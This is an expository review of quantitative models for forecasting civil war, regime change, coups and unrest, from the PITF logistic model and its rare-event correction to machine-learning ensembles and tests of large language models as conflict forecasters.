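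The figure of 157 for adverse regime changes partly reflects how the event is defined. Most of these events are large falls on the Polity scale, and full autocracies are usually too near the bottom to fall that far, which explains part of their low risk. Comparing the two kinds of democracy avoids most of this problem, because both have room to fall. The odds of an adverse regime change are still about 45 times as high in a factional partial democracy as in a full democracy.

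### Why a sampled risk of 87% is not a real one

Goldstone and colleagues sorted their sample by estimated risk and divided it into tenths. In the top tenth, 87% of the country-years had an onset two years later. The share was 61% in the next tenth and 44% in the one after that, and the bottom two tenths had no onsets. The model clearly separates the cases from the controls, but the 87% should not be presented to a government as the chance that a country in the top tenth will collapse.

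Onsets make up 25% of the sample but only 1.9% of country-years in the world. The sample has three stable country-years for every onset, while the world has about 52, so each control represents about 17 stable country-years. Out of every 100 country-years in the top tenth, 87 are onsets and 13 are controls. Those 13 controls represent about 224 stable country-years, so the real risk is closer to 87/(87 + 224), or 28%.

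King and Zeng give the general correction, which changes only the constant in the logistic regression:

corrected *b*₀ = *b*₀ − ln[((1 − *τ*)/*τ*) × (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*))]

Here *τ* is the base rate in the world and *ȳ* is the share of events in the sample. With *τ* = 0.019 and *ȳ* = 0.25,

corrected *b*₀ = *b*₀ − ln(51.6 × 0.333) = *b*₀ − ln 17.2 = *b*₀ − 2.85

Subtracting 2.85 from the constant divides every country's odds by 17.2. A sampled risk of 87% means odds of 0.87/0.13, or 6.69. Dividing by 17.2 gives odds of 0.389, which is again a probability of 28%. The same calculation turns 61% into 8% and 44% into 4%. The other coefficients don't change, so the odds ratios and the ranking of countries stay the same.

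Forecasts made without the correction can greatly overstate risk. King (2005), in *State Failure*, recalls that the task force's earlier forecasts lacked it. The group had reported a 72% risk of state failure for Brazil and 45% for Somalia, when its model, correctly interpreted, implied 11% and 4%. In a footnote to its 2010 article, the team warned that the scores from its matched model were not estimates of actual risk. For its later tests, the team fitted a separate version with region indicators instead of matched groups and applied King and Zeng's correction.

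The 28% is still approximate. The correction assumes that the controls are a random sample of all stable country-years, but the PITF team matched them to onsets, so controls from different regions represent different numbers of stable years. According to Goldstone and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa had about as many stable country-years as the region made up of North Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia, but 49 episodes against 32. With three controls for every onset, a sub-Saharan control therefore represents fewer stable years than one from the other region. The sample also leaves out countries that had recently been unstable or soon would be. Many of these probably had high risk scores without an onset in the year in question, so including them would add false alarms to the top tenth and bring its estimated risk below 28%.

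### The test on 1995 to 2004

Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well an analyst with their model in 1994 would have forecast instability over the next ten years. They fitted the coefficients to sample data up to 1994 and used each country's 1993 figures to rank countries by risk of an onset in 1995. They then added the 1995 data, refitted the coefficients and ranked countries for 1996 using their 1994 figures. They repeated this for each year to 2004. The rankings covered 1,246 country-years and included every country in the team's data except those less than two years old or already in an episode of instability.

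Of the 21 onsets in those years, 18 occurred in countries the model had placed in the top fifth, including 14 in the top tenth. A random ranking would have put about four in the top fifth. None occurred in the bottom two fifths. This result is impressive, and it answers one worry about the sample because the model ranked the doubtful cases along with the clear ones.

It also allows a rough check on the corrected risks. Onsets are much more common in the sample than in the world, so the sample's top tenth represents a smaller share of the world's country-years. If each control counts as 17 stable years, the sample's top two tenths represent about the riskiest 8% of the world's country-years, with a corrected risk of 14%. In the test, the top tenth contained roughly 125 country-years and 14 onsets, an onset rate of 11%. The two figures are close, considering how rough the correction is.

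However, the test was not a true forecast. Refitting the model each year kept later events out of the coefficients, but the team had selected the four predictors, the five types of government and the threshold of four neighbours using data for 1955 to 2003, which covers nine of the ten test years. An analyst in 1994 would not have had this model and might have picked a worse one.

Four of the 21 onsets (Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004) are closer to a fair test because the team added them to its records only after choosing the model. The model ranked three of the four in the top fifth. A random ranking would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so the result is encouraging, though four cases is a very small sample.

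The analyst in the exercise also had two smaller advantages. The analyst could use the onsets of 1995 to forecast 1996, which a real forecast from 1994 data could not have done. The rule for choosing controls also drew on later years. Neither is likely to have changed the rankings much, since each year adds only a few cases to the sample. The selection of variables is a more serious problem, and the only way to avoid it is to test the model on onsets after 2004.

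### Fearon and Laitin's variables

The best-known rival model came from James Fearon and David Laitin, who argued in 2003 that civil wars break out where conditions favour rebels over a weak state. Goldstone and colleagues took ten variables from that work, including income per person, population, mountainous terrain, oil exports and ethnic diversity, and fitted them to their own cases. Both models used the same 115 onsets, 335 controls and two-year lead.

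A model using Fearon and Laitin's variables classified 71% of the onsets correctly, compared with 82% for the PITF model. The figures were 69% and 81% for civil wars alone, and 79% and 88% for adverse regime changes. In each comparison, the team set the cut-off between "stable" and "unstable" so that each model was about equally accurate on onsets and controls. This kept either model from scoring better on onsets just by classifying more cases as unstable. Averaged over the three sets of controls, the model using Fearon and Laitin's variables misclassified 32 onsets and 95 controls, while the PITF model misclassified 21 onsets and 60 controls.

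The Fearon and Laitin model fitted the data less well than the PITF model, even though it had more coefficients to adjust (ten against seven). But the PITF team had searched many variables for those that worked best on these same onsets. Fearon and Laitin had designed their model to explain civil wars, not to forecast a broader set of crises two years ahead. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that institutions matter more than income, especially since income remained significant in the Fearon and Laitin model and one of the PITF model's predictors, infant mortality, moves closely with income.

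The team also tried neural networks, which can learn curved relationships and combinations of predictors without a formula chosen in advance. The networks did not forecast substantially better than the simple regression. This was a surprise, because King reports that neural networks and other methods had improved on the task force's earlier models, even after correction.

A possible explanation is that the five types of government already capture the important pattern. Risk is low in full autocracies, high in some of the regimes in between and low again in full democracies. A regression on the plain Polity score would miss this pattern, but a neural network could detect it. Building it into the categories leaves less for the network to detect, and 117 onsets are few for learning subtler patterns. Goldstone and colleagues cite a similar suggestion by Michael Ward and Kristin Bakke, who had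 also found that replacing categories with continuous measures did not improve accuracy.

### The dispute over factionalism

James Raymond Vreeland thinks the model's strongest predictor is suspect. In *The effect of political regime on civil war* (2008), he points out that Polity's 1989 coding rules described factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and said that in extreme cases it could take the form of civil war. A study that uses this category to predict civil war may therefore be using violence to predict violence. When Vreeland removed the components containing the category from the Polity index, the well-known link between anocracy and civil war disappeared.

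This objection matters less for pure forecasting. If street violence this year helps predict a civil war two years later, a forecaster should use it. But Goldstone and colleagues also draw a causal conclusion, that political institutions matter more than economic conditions, demography or geography. If the factional category is largely a record of unrest, the model gives that conclusion much less support.

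The team tested this objection by adding direct measures of civil violence and protest, from the Banks Cross-Polity Survey, to the four predictors. If factionalism were only a stand-in for unrest, its odds ratio should have dropped sharply once the model included unrest directly. Neither the odds ratios for the types of government nor the model's accuracy changed significantly. Goldstone and colleagues concluded that the category captures a polarised relationship among political elites, not violence as such.

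This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it depends on how well the Banks data measure unrest. Polity's coders read histories of each country and may have picked up intimidation and local clashes that the Banks data missed. In that case, factionalism would keep its predictive power after the adjustment even though it was still partly a measure of violence.

The wording of the category doesn't settle the matter either. The Polity manual's later entry for "factional" doesn't mention violence, but *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, by Marshall and Cole, includes terrorist campaigns and a "heightened risk of violent riots and armed clashes" in its description of advanced factionalism. That description carries some weight because Monty Marshall co-authored both the 2010 model and the Polity IV documentation.

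Hindsight is a further problem, for forecasters as much as for theorists. A coder who knows that a country fell into civil war in 1991 may be more likely to code its politics in 1989 as factional. Controlling for violence in 1989 would not remove that bias. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but researchers do review old codes. Marshall and Cole went back over every change in the Polity data since 1955 to document and confirm periods of factionalism.

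They found that nearly two-thirds of the factional periods between 1955 and 2018 led to an onset of instability. Some of these periods may count as leading to instability only by definition, because their definition of factionalism includes years in which central authority had collapsed, and PITF counts such a collapse as instability. The finding may therefore support the model less strongly than it appears to.

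The dispute over factionalism is part of a wider argument about regimes that fall between autocracy and democracy. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* notes that scholars have challenged most findings that link civil war to a country's level of democracy, often because the measures combine too many things. It uses V-Dem's more detailed data to separate them. For the PITF model, a convincing answer to Vreeland would need factionalism codes recorded before the outcomes were known.

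## Machine-learning models for rare events

A logistic regression with four predictors leaves most of the available data unused. It also misses any pattern not specified in its formula, such as a predictor that matters only in some kinds of country. Machine-learning methods search for such patterns automatically, but they increase the risk of overfitting, which is already high when onsets are rare.

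### A small decision tree

A decision tree sorts country-years into groups using a series of yes-or-no conditions. The tree below uses two predictors and invented data for 1,000 country-years, 20 of which were followed by an onset of instability.

| Factional politics | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | Country-years | Onsets | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Above 60 | 50 | 9 | 18% |
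| Yes | 60 or fewer | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| No | Above 60 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| No | 60 or fewer | 600 | 4 | 0.7% |

To grow the tree, the computer tries every column and every cut-off and keeps the split that leaves the groups most uniform. A common measure is the Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of onsets in a group. It is zero if a group contains only onsets or no onsets. For the whole table it is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0392. Splitting on factional politics lowers the average, weighted by group size, to 0.0378, while splitting at 60 infant deaths lowers it only to 0.0386. The tree therefore splits on factional politics first and on infant mortality second.

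In this table, high infant mortality multiplies the odds of an onset by about 11 in factional countries and by about 3 elsewhere. Plain logistic regression has one coefficient for infant mortality, so it gives both groups the same odds ratio unless the modeller adds an interaction term. A tree captures the interaction without that term, and it can also represent a risk that jumps at a threshold instead of rising steadily.

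A single tree is unreliable, though. The 18% comes from nine onsets, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 31%. If a few onsets had happened elsewhere, the tree might have had a different first split, which would have changed everything below it.

### Forests, boosting, penalties and averages

A random forest reduces this instability by averaging hundreds of trees. Each tree uses a random draw of rows, with replacement, and considers only a random selection of columns at each split. Any given onset is missing from about 37% of the trees, so no single case can dominate the forecast. The average also changes more smoothly than the four steps in the table.

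Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Suppose the model starts by giving every row the base rate of 2%. In the riskiest group of the invented table, the observed rate is 18%, so the forecast is 16 points too low. The next tree estimates a correction, but the modeller applies only a fraction of it, typically one tenth. The standard calculation then raises the group's forecast from 2% to 4.4%. Hundreds of later trees make further small corrections, and the modeller tries to stop before they start fitting coincidences. Boosting can pick up weak patterns that a forest averages away, but it needs more careful tuning.

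Penalised logistic regression keeps the ordinary formula but discourages large coefficients. The computer minimises

−log(likelihood) + *λ* × [*α* Σ|*b*ⱼ| + ((1 − *α*)/2) Σ*b*ⱼ²]

where the likelihood measures how well the model fits the training data and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With *α* = 0, the method is ridge regression, which shrinks every coefficient towards zero. With *α* = 1, it is the lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those columns. Values in between give the elastic net. None of these can find a threshold or a combination that the modeller did not supply as a column. Their advantage is that they can handle hundreds of overlapping columns, with which plain logistic regression would overfit badly or fail to produce stable coefficients. If infant mortality, life expectancy and income all carry the same information, ridge regression divides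 the weight among them, while the lasso may keep one almost arbitrarily.

Model averaging combines the probabilities from different methods. If three models give a country a 4%, 10% and 16% probability of onset, the unweighted average is 10%. The squared error of this average can't be larger than the mean of the three models' squared errors, and it is often smaller than any of them when the models make different mistakes. Modellers can estimate weights that favour the better models, but those estimates rely on the same few onsets and may mostly reflect noise.

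### Why a few hundred events limit the gain

Each split in a tree divides the onsets among smaller groups. One of the four groups in the invented table already has only one onset, and splitting the groups by a third predictor would leave some with none.

V-Dem's forecasts of democratic decline show how few events a model may be trained on. A 4% event rate in about 7,000 country-years gives some 280 positive rows. Since the outcome covers two years, most declines appear in two rows, so there may be only about 150 separate events for a model with more than 400 predictor columns. Some of those columns will match the events by chance. Penalties, random draws and early stopping all reduce this overfitting, but they make the model simpler and so give up some of the flexibility that was the reason for using it.

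Flexible methods show larger gains in studies that count every year of an ongoing conflict as an event, because those studies have more positive country-years and these are easier to predict. A dispute over whether random forests beat logistic regression at forecasting civil war also depended largely on how researchers had tested the two methods.

### Rebalancing the data

With a 2% base rate, a model that gives every country-year a low risk has a small average error. Many modellers therefore rebalance the training data so that onsets count for more. Class weighting multiplies the penalty for errors on onsets. Oversampling copies onset rows or creates artificial ones by mixing the values of real rows. Undersampling discards stable country-years, as the PITF team did when it took three controls for each onset.

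In the invented table of 20 onsets and 980 stable country-years, giving each onset a weight of 49 makes the two groups count equally. Copying the onsets until there are 980 has nearly the same effect. So does keeping only 20 stable rows, but this discards the other 960. None of these methods adds information about how conflicts begin. Copying can make overfitting worse, because a random forest will then have each copied onset in almost every tree. If the modeller makes the copies before dividing the data, the same onset may appear in both the training and the test rows, which is leakage. An artificial onset made by interpolating between two real ones, such as a row halfway between Rwanda in 1993 and Yugoslavia in 1990, describes no country that ever existed.

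Rebalancing also inflates the predicted probabilities, as the PITF team's sampling did. Giving the rare events a weight of *w* multiplies the odds of every forecast by about *w*. With a weight of 49, a true risk of 2% becomes a forecast of 50%, and 10% becomes 84%. A modeller who only wants to flag more countries could keep the data unweighted and lower the cut-off from 50% to 2%.

Dividing the odds of each score by *w* reverses the change, which for logistic regression amounts to King and Zeng's correction. This adjustment is less dependable for forests and boosting, whose scores often depart from true probabilities for other reasons. The usual remedy is to recalibrate on separate rows that have the real base rate. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the model's score as its only predictor. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can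 correct more complicated distortions than Platt scaling but needs more events. Setting aside a fifth of a dataset with 100 onsets leaves only about 20 onsets for recalibration.

### Democratic decline and social unrest

V-Dem estimates the risk that a country will fall to a lower category of democracy within two years by averaging, with equal weights, the predictions of an elastic-net logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model. The data begin in 1970 and cover up to 169 countries a year. They include V-Dem's own ratings, UN figures on population and GDP, and records of coups, armed conflicts and ethnic groups' access to power. V-Dem's separate forecasts for six areas of politics use 12 random forests, one for improvement and one for decline in each area.

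To test the averaged model, V-Dem trained it on data from 1970 to 2009 and used the 2010 figures to forecast 2011 and 2012. It then added a year of training data and repeated the process. Across test forecasts from 2010 to 2019, the AUC was 0.85 and the AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, was 0.45. This means that, averaged over all levels of recall, a little under half of the flagged cases were real events. V-Dem compares this score with 0.04 for a forecast that gives every country the base rate.

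That is a strong result for such a rare event, but the comparison favors the model. The share of countries in decline varied from 1.4% to 10% from year to year, so the chance level in the test decade may have been above 0.04. A logistic regression with a handful of predictors would be a harder baseline to beat and would show how much the other 400 columns contribute. The two-year window could also have caused leakage. A row with 2009 predictors has an outcome that covers 2010 and 2011, so a forecaster at the end of 2010 would not yet have had the complete outcome. If V-Dem trained on such rows, some leakage entered each test, though only from the last year of training data.

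The International Monetary Fund's social unrest model, which Redl and Hlatshwayo published in 2021, uses more than 340 indicators for 125 countries and forecasts about two-thirds of cases correctly. Its usefulness depends on how its errors are split between missed events and false alarms. If unrest broke out in 12 of the 125 countries in a year, and the model was right about two-thirds of the countries with unrest and two-thirds of those without, it would flag 8 of the 12 outbreaks. It would also flag about 38 countries where nothing happened, so fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct. A forecast of no unrest anywhere would be correct for 113 countries, or 90%, but would miss all 12 outbreaks. The model would therefore be more useful than its lower accuracy suggests, but a government would still need to check its warnings before acting on them.

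### Armed and unarmed uprisings

*When the Levee Breaks* (Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari, 2022) provides the most extensive comparison of algorithms. It forecasts armed campaigns, unarmed campaigns and a combined category one year ahead. A campaign counted if it had at least 1,000 participants, lasted at least a week and aimed at a fundamental change such as removing the government. Armed campaigns were under way in 15.4% of the 2,065 country-years and unarmed ones in 6%.

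One study tried eight algorithms, including plain and penalised logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network. It also tried five ensembles that combined all eight, one with equal weights and four with estimated weights. Each algorithm had three versions. The first used seven structural predictors, such as income, population and ethnic diversity. The second used the structural predictors plus yearly counts of political events from news reports, and the third used the structural predictors plus the previous year's conflict status. The training data ran from 1995 to 2008 and the test data from 2009 to 2012.

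Without the previous year's conflict status as a predictor, the best AUC was 0.978 for armed campaigns, 0.829 for unarmed campaigns and 0.921 for the two combined. Tree-based methods did best, with an AUPRC 12 to 26 points higher than that of logistic regression with the same predictors. None of the averaged ensembles consistently beat gradient boosting alone.

The gain over logistic regression is large, but these models predict whether a campaign will be under way, not whether one will begin. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari acknowledge that the event counts may partly record conflicts already in progress. The structural predictors could give the trees similar information. Ethnic diversity, religious diversity and population change so slowly that together they almost identify a country. A tree can therefore isolate Colombia's rows, for example, and assign them a high probability of war because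 Colombia is usually at war. Logistic regression cannot do this with one coefficient per column. Identifying countries in this way would explain why the tree-based models performed almost as well as those that included the previous year's conflict status, but it would help much less in forecasting a war in a country with no recent history of one.

The boosting model with event counts had mixed results for the Arab Spring in 2011. It gave Egypt a 50.7% chance of an unarmed uprising and Morocco 97.5%, but Tunisia 0.3%, Bahrain 0.2% and Jordan 0.1%. The dataset records an unarmed uprising in all five countries. Libya and Yemen had no forecasts because of missing data. Unarmed uprisings were harder to forecast than armed ones with every algorithm, so Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari suspect that the predictors are the main weakness.

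### News topics and civic-space data

Forecasters can improve their predictors by using data that change faster, such as newspaper articles. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used a topic model to sort large archives of news by subject. A topic model is an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It might group "ceasefire", "troops" and "rebels" in one topic and "exports", "tariffs" and "prices" in another. Mueller and Rauh then calculated the share of each country's coverage on each topic. In their 2018 work, they used yearly shares to forecast civil war in the following year.

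Topic shares can help most where a country has no recent conflict. A model that relies on past violence gives all such countries a similar risk, even though their news coverage may differ. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), Mueller and Rauh's topics have predictive power even in countries with no previous conflict. Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From newswire to nexus*, also see promise in the approach but point out that these models usually reduce the news to 15 to 25 topics and ignore what the articles report. An article about a government agreeing to talks and one about a government refusing them could have nearly the same mix of topics.

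Gaps in news coverage also affect news-based models. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) found that the most covered of 22 conflict zones received 224 times as much English-language coverage as the least covered. In a country with few articles, a few stories can sharply change the topic shares even if the risk stays the same.

*New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) uses more specific news data, the Machine Learning for Peace counts of events such as arrests, censorship and declarations of martial law. A gradient-boosting model uses the previous 12 months of counts to forecast the onset of armed conflict and of serious US travel advisories, three and six months ahead. The table gives the results for forecasts of a single month. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability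 and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Outcome and horizon | Test | Onsets tested | AUC | AUPRC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict, 3 months | July to December 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Armed conflict, 3 months | Rolling, many periods | 67 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Armed conflict, 6 months | Rolling, many periods | 64 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Travel advisory, 3 months | Rolling, many periods | 111 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
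| Travel advisory, 6 months | Rolling, many periods | 109 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The perfect scores in the first row come from one onset, in Mali in September 2023. Mali had been at war for much of the previous decade, so an analyst without a model would probably have ranked it high too. The rolling test, which repeatedly retrained the model and checked it on the following months, is far more informative. In that test, the AUPRC for armed conflict was only two or three times the chance level of about 0.01.

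Travel advisories were much easier to forecast. Allowing a margin of one month on either side raised the AUPRC to 0.54 at three months and 0.57 at six. Some of these advisories concerned disasters, crime or COVID-19, so forecasting them well does not show that a model can forecast political instability. Soltani and colleagues credit the civic data partly because the boosting model relied on them heavily, but a predictor can rank high in a model without improving its forecasts. Refitting the model without the civic data and comparing the scores would test their contribution directly.

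The Brier scores for travel advisories indicate that the model's probabilities are unreliable, although Soltani and colleagues interpret them as a sign of reliability. New advisories occurred in 1.42% of country-months, so a constant forecast of 1.42% would have a Brier score of 0.014, about a tenth of the model's 0.14. To score 0.14, the model must have assigned a high risk to many months without a new advisory. A forecast of about 36% for every such month would produce a similar score. Rebalancing without recalibration typically has this effect, but the scores alone cannot establish the cause. The model's percentages are not useful, though its ranking of countries may be.

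### Large language models

Language models can read news articles directly. In the best-designed recent test, Nemkova asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, two general-purpose models from 2024, whether violence would escalate in 660 held-out cases from 22 countries. One baseline was a logistic regression that used 11 predictors from the period just before each forecast and did not include the country's identity.

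The logistic regression performed best at every level of media coverage that could be compared. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.402. Llama forecast escalation in every case from the least covered countries, so it did no better there than a rule that always predicts escalation. GPT-4o forecast no escalation in every case from the most covered countries and missed all five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of responding to recent changes. Giving the same forecast for a whole group of countries is a clear failure, even with only five escalations in the most covered group.

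The winning F1 score of 0.402 is also modest. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses a similar task, defining escalation as deaths over the next 14 days exceeding the two-week baseline by more than 30%. Escalations made up 21% of its main test set of 310 cases from five countries. At that rate, always forecasting escalation would give an F1 of 0.35, not far below the winning score.

Language models also bring a new form of leakage. A forecaster can keep later years out of a logistic regression by removing the rows, but a language model's training text may describe the outcome. Any such leakage in Nemkova's test should have helped the language models, and they still performed worse, which strengthens the result. But both models are two years old, so their failure is weak evidence about the much more capable systems available in late 2026.

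The earlier study by Nemkova and colleagues is harder to interpret. They asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 for monthly forecasts in five countries between 2020 and 2024, with and without recent news. Both models' training data included text from after the start of that period, and the study had no statistical baseline. In Somalia, 83% of GPT-4's forecasts without news were correct when the researchers converted its predicted death counts into categories, but its precision and recall there, as in the other four countries, are exactly those of a forecaster who puts every month in the same category. The apparent benefit of news in Israel, where GPT-4's average error fell from 218 deaths to 94, is also doubtful. All of GPT-4's scores with news there match Llama 2's scores without news to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

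*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* uses more recent cases, from late 2023 to early 2026, and a second set of 300 cases from 12 other countries. The language model's input includes scores from a random forest and a boosting model. A good forecast could therefore come mostly from these tree models, so the fair baseline is their performance without the language model. Splitting the cases by date keeps later outcomes out of the tree models' training data, but a language model's training data may still include them.

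Croicu and von der Maase retrained two language models on newswire reports instead of prompting a general-purpose chatbot. The models forecast whether fighting between specific pairs of armed actors would escalate, decline or stay level, and they outperformed models that used only the history of the conflict. The test covered the 25 pairs with the most news coverage, so it provides little evidence about obscure or new conflicts. One of the two models, Mistral 7B, was released in 2023, after part of the test period, so its original training data might have included reports of some outcomes. The other, DeBERTa, was released in 2020, before any of the outcomes, so its results are more reliable evidence that the news text itself improves forecasts.

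## Which predictors recur across studies

Researchers agree on few of the many predictors of conflict they have proposed. Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models*, compared four of the best-known studies of civil war and counted 26 predictors, only four of which appeared in every study. Some broad themes recur: past conflict, poverty, population, type of government, trouble in neighbouring countries, the exclusion of ethnic groups and economic shocks. Their importance varies with the event being forecast and how researchers define it.

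### The evidence by outcome

The table below compares results from four studies. Goldstone and colleagues and Baillie and colleagues both used the PITF record, in which adverse regime change is the closest category to democratic breakdown. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, forecast changes of leader that break a country's laws or conventions, such as those caused by coups, revolts and mass protests. The most recent study is by Ivan Chernomorchenko, Ilya Medvedev and Andrey Korotayev of HSE University in Moscow, which announced it in *A Study on the Factors of Revolutionary Destabilization*. They ranked predictors of armed and unarmed uprisings from 1950 to 2022 in sub-Saharan Africa, Asia and a Middle East defined to include North Africa and Central Asia. Unarmed uprisings are the closest match to mass unrest, but include only campaigns for regime change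 or secession.

"Higher" means the predictor is associated with higher risk. "Unclear" means the estimate is compatible with no relationship, and a dash means the predictor is not in the final model or the published ranking. A dagger marks rows where studies of similar outcomes have conflicting results.

| Predictor | Goldstone and colleagues: civil war | Goldstone and colleagues: adverse regime change | Baillie and colleagues: all instability | HSE: armed uprising | Beger and colleagues: irregular leadership change | HSE: unarmed uprising |
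|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent conflict † | — | — | Lower | Higher | Higher | — |
| High infant mortality or low income | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher in the Middle East | Higher | Lower in sub-Saharan Africa |
| Large or dense population | — | — | — | Higher | Unclear | Higher |
| Factional or partly democratic government | Higher | Higher | Higher | Varies by region | Higher (weak evidence) | Higher in the Middle East |
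| Conflict or protest nearby † | Higher | Unclear | — | Unclear | Higher (weak evidence) | Higher in the Middle East and Asia |
| Excluded ethnic groups | Higher | Unclear | — | Higher in sub-Saharan Africa | Unclear | Higher in Asia |
| Economic shocks † | Not selected | Not selected | — | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. Baillie and colleagues used the PITF team's five types of government and drew their candidate predictors mostly from those that earlier researchers had found important. A predictor that was introduced early has therefore had more chances to recur.

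The studies disagree most sharply about past conflict. Jetter and colleagues tested 34 candidate predictors on 175 countries, using a method that estimates how likely each one is to belong in the model. They found that past conflict was the strongest predictor of civil conflict after the Cold War. In one of their simpler regressions, each extra year of peace before 1991 was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of civil war between 1992 and 2017. But in Baillie and colleagues' models, risk rises with years of stability.

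Much of this difference probably comes from how the data tables were built. Jetter and colleagues' main outcome is any year of conflict, and 34 of their countries were already in conflict in 1991, so many of their cases are continuations. Baillie and colleagues removed ongoing conflicts. The PITF's five-year rule also doesn't count a relapse in the third year of peace as a new onset, so the rule itself makes the early years of peace look safe. If it also shaped Baillie and colleagues' onsets, it could produce their result without any real protective effect. Baillie and colleagues suggest instead that a country leaving a crisis may lack the people and resources for another one.

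Part of the link between population and conflict may also be an artefact of fixed thresholds. UCDP's threshold is 25 battle deaths whatever the size of the country, so a rebellion that kills a given share of the population is more likely to pass it in India than in Bhutan. Jetter and colleagues include population for this reason. The threshold of 1,000 participants in Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's data has a similar effect, and population is among their most important predictors of both armed and unarmed campaigns.

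Poverty is associated with more civil war but not clearly with more unarmed uprisings. In sub-Saharan Africa, the HSE team found fewer unarmed uprisings where infant mortality was higher. In a Russian-language systematic review, *Количественный анализ политических факторов революционной дестабилизации*, Korotayev and Zhdanov (2023) report that the same political factor can affect armed and unarmed uprisings differently. Elections, for instance, raise the risk of unarmed ones. A model that combines the two outcomes may therefore hide a real relationship.

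Nonviolent uprisings have no predictor as dominant as past conflict is for armed ones. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari report that Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder earlier built four models from rival theories of protest. The best one emphasised political opportunities, but all four forecast poorly. In *Towards Forecasting the Probability of Unarmed Revolutionary Destabilization Using Machine Learning Methods*, Medvedev lists a large population, high food inflation, a long-serving leader, a middling level of development and an intermediate type of regime as predictors. Several of these also appear in the HSE results, but Medvedev worked on both studies.

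Studies may disagree about economic shocks because of differences in timing. The PITF team, which rejected economic growth and inflation as predictors, used figures from two years before onset, whereas Beger and colleagues used monthly data and found a clear link with inflation. A price shock that brings down a government within months would show up in monthly data but could easily be missing from figures recorded two years earlier.

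### Coups and irregular leadership changes

Beger and colleagues' review of coup research separates the conditions that make a country vulnerable from the events that set off a coup. Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer measured vulnerability by the strength of civil society, the government's legitimacy and past coups. Jonathan Powell found that the military's cohesion, its soldiers' satisfaction and its size relative to the population help predict whether it will attempt a coup. Other researchers found that recessions make coups more likely and that leaders who lose a foreign war are more likely to lose power irregularly.

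Beger and colleagues based their own forecasts on 45 irregular leadership changes between March 2001 and March 2014. Classic military coups made up 35% of these and mass protests another 38%, so the results are only partly about coups. Low income per person put countries at risk, high inflation brought leadership changes forward, and large foreign reserves delayed them. Beger and colleagues think reserves may help a government pay for repression or buy off dissent.

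They were also surprised to find that conflict in neighbouring countries delayed leadership changes, but the data don't support this finding (*p* = 0.75). Resistance movements in neighbouring countries were associated with earlier leadership changes (*p* = 0.07). If that link is real, a nearby resistance movement may be a greater threat to a leader's hold on office than a nearby war.

### Statistical significance and forecasting value

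Most predictors in the conflict literature are there because studies found them statistically significant. A result is significant if chance would rarely produce one as strong when the predictor and the outcome are unrelated, but a significant predictor can still be nearly useless for forecasting.

Suppose a dataset has 7,500 country-years, half of them in mountainous countries. The mountainous half contains 100 onsets and the other half contains 50. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 samples, so the predictor is highly significant. But a forecaster using only this predictor would give mountainous countries a 2.7% chance of onset each year and the others 1.3%. The AUC is 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With ten times as many country-years and the same rates, the result would be even more significant, but the AUC would still be 0.59.

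In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) tested two of the most influential models of civil war, one by Fearon and Laitin and one by Collier and Hoeffler. They removed predictors one at a time and measured how much worse each model became at separating cases with an onset from cases without. Removing many of the statistically significant predictors made little difference, while removing income per person or population made the most. They argue that researchers had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance on where conflict would begin. They expected the field to make little progress beyond broad statements about income and population unless researchers tested their models on separate data.

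A predictor can improve forecasts without being statistically significant. When two predictors carry nearly the same information, their separate effects are hard to estimate precisely, and both may be insignificant. Removing both can make forecasts much less accurate, even if removing either one alone makes little difference.

Beger and colleagues built seven small models, each on a different theme, and combined them with weights that reflected each model's past accuracy and how much its forecasts differed from the others'. The financial model received a weight of 0.006, even though inflation and reserves were both highly significant in it. The contagion model received 0.681, although neither of its two predictors of timing was significant at the usual 5% level.

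These weights do not reliably rank the themes either. A model of public discontent had a weight of 0.007, but its AUC in the final test was 0.820, compared with 0.814 for the contagion model and 0.787 for the financial model. That test contained only eight country-months with a leadership change, too few to tell which of the three models predicts best.

### A model with three predictors

Baillie and colleagues selected predictors by forecasting performance from the start. They tested each candidate alone, kept the best, then tested each of the others alongside it, and continued until the improvement was no longer significant. For each comparison, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) over 200 rounds of forecasts, with ten years drawn at random from 1975 to 1999 in each round.

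| Predictors | AUPRC, one-year model | AUPRC, two-year model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of government | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| + infant mortality | 0.093 | 0.095 |
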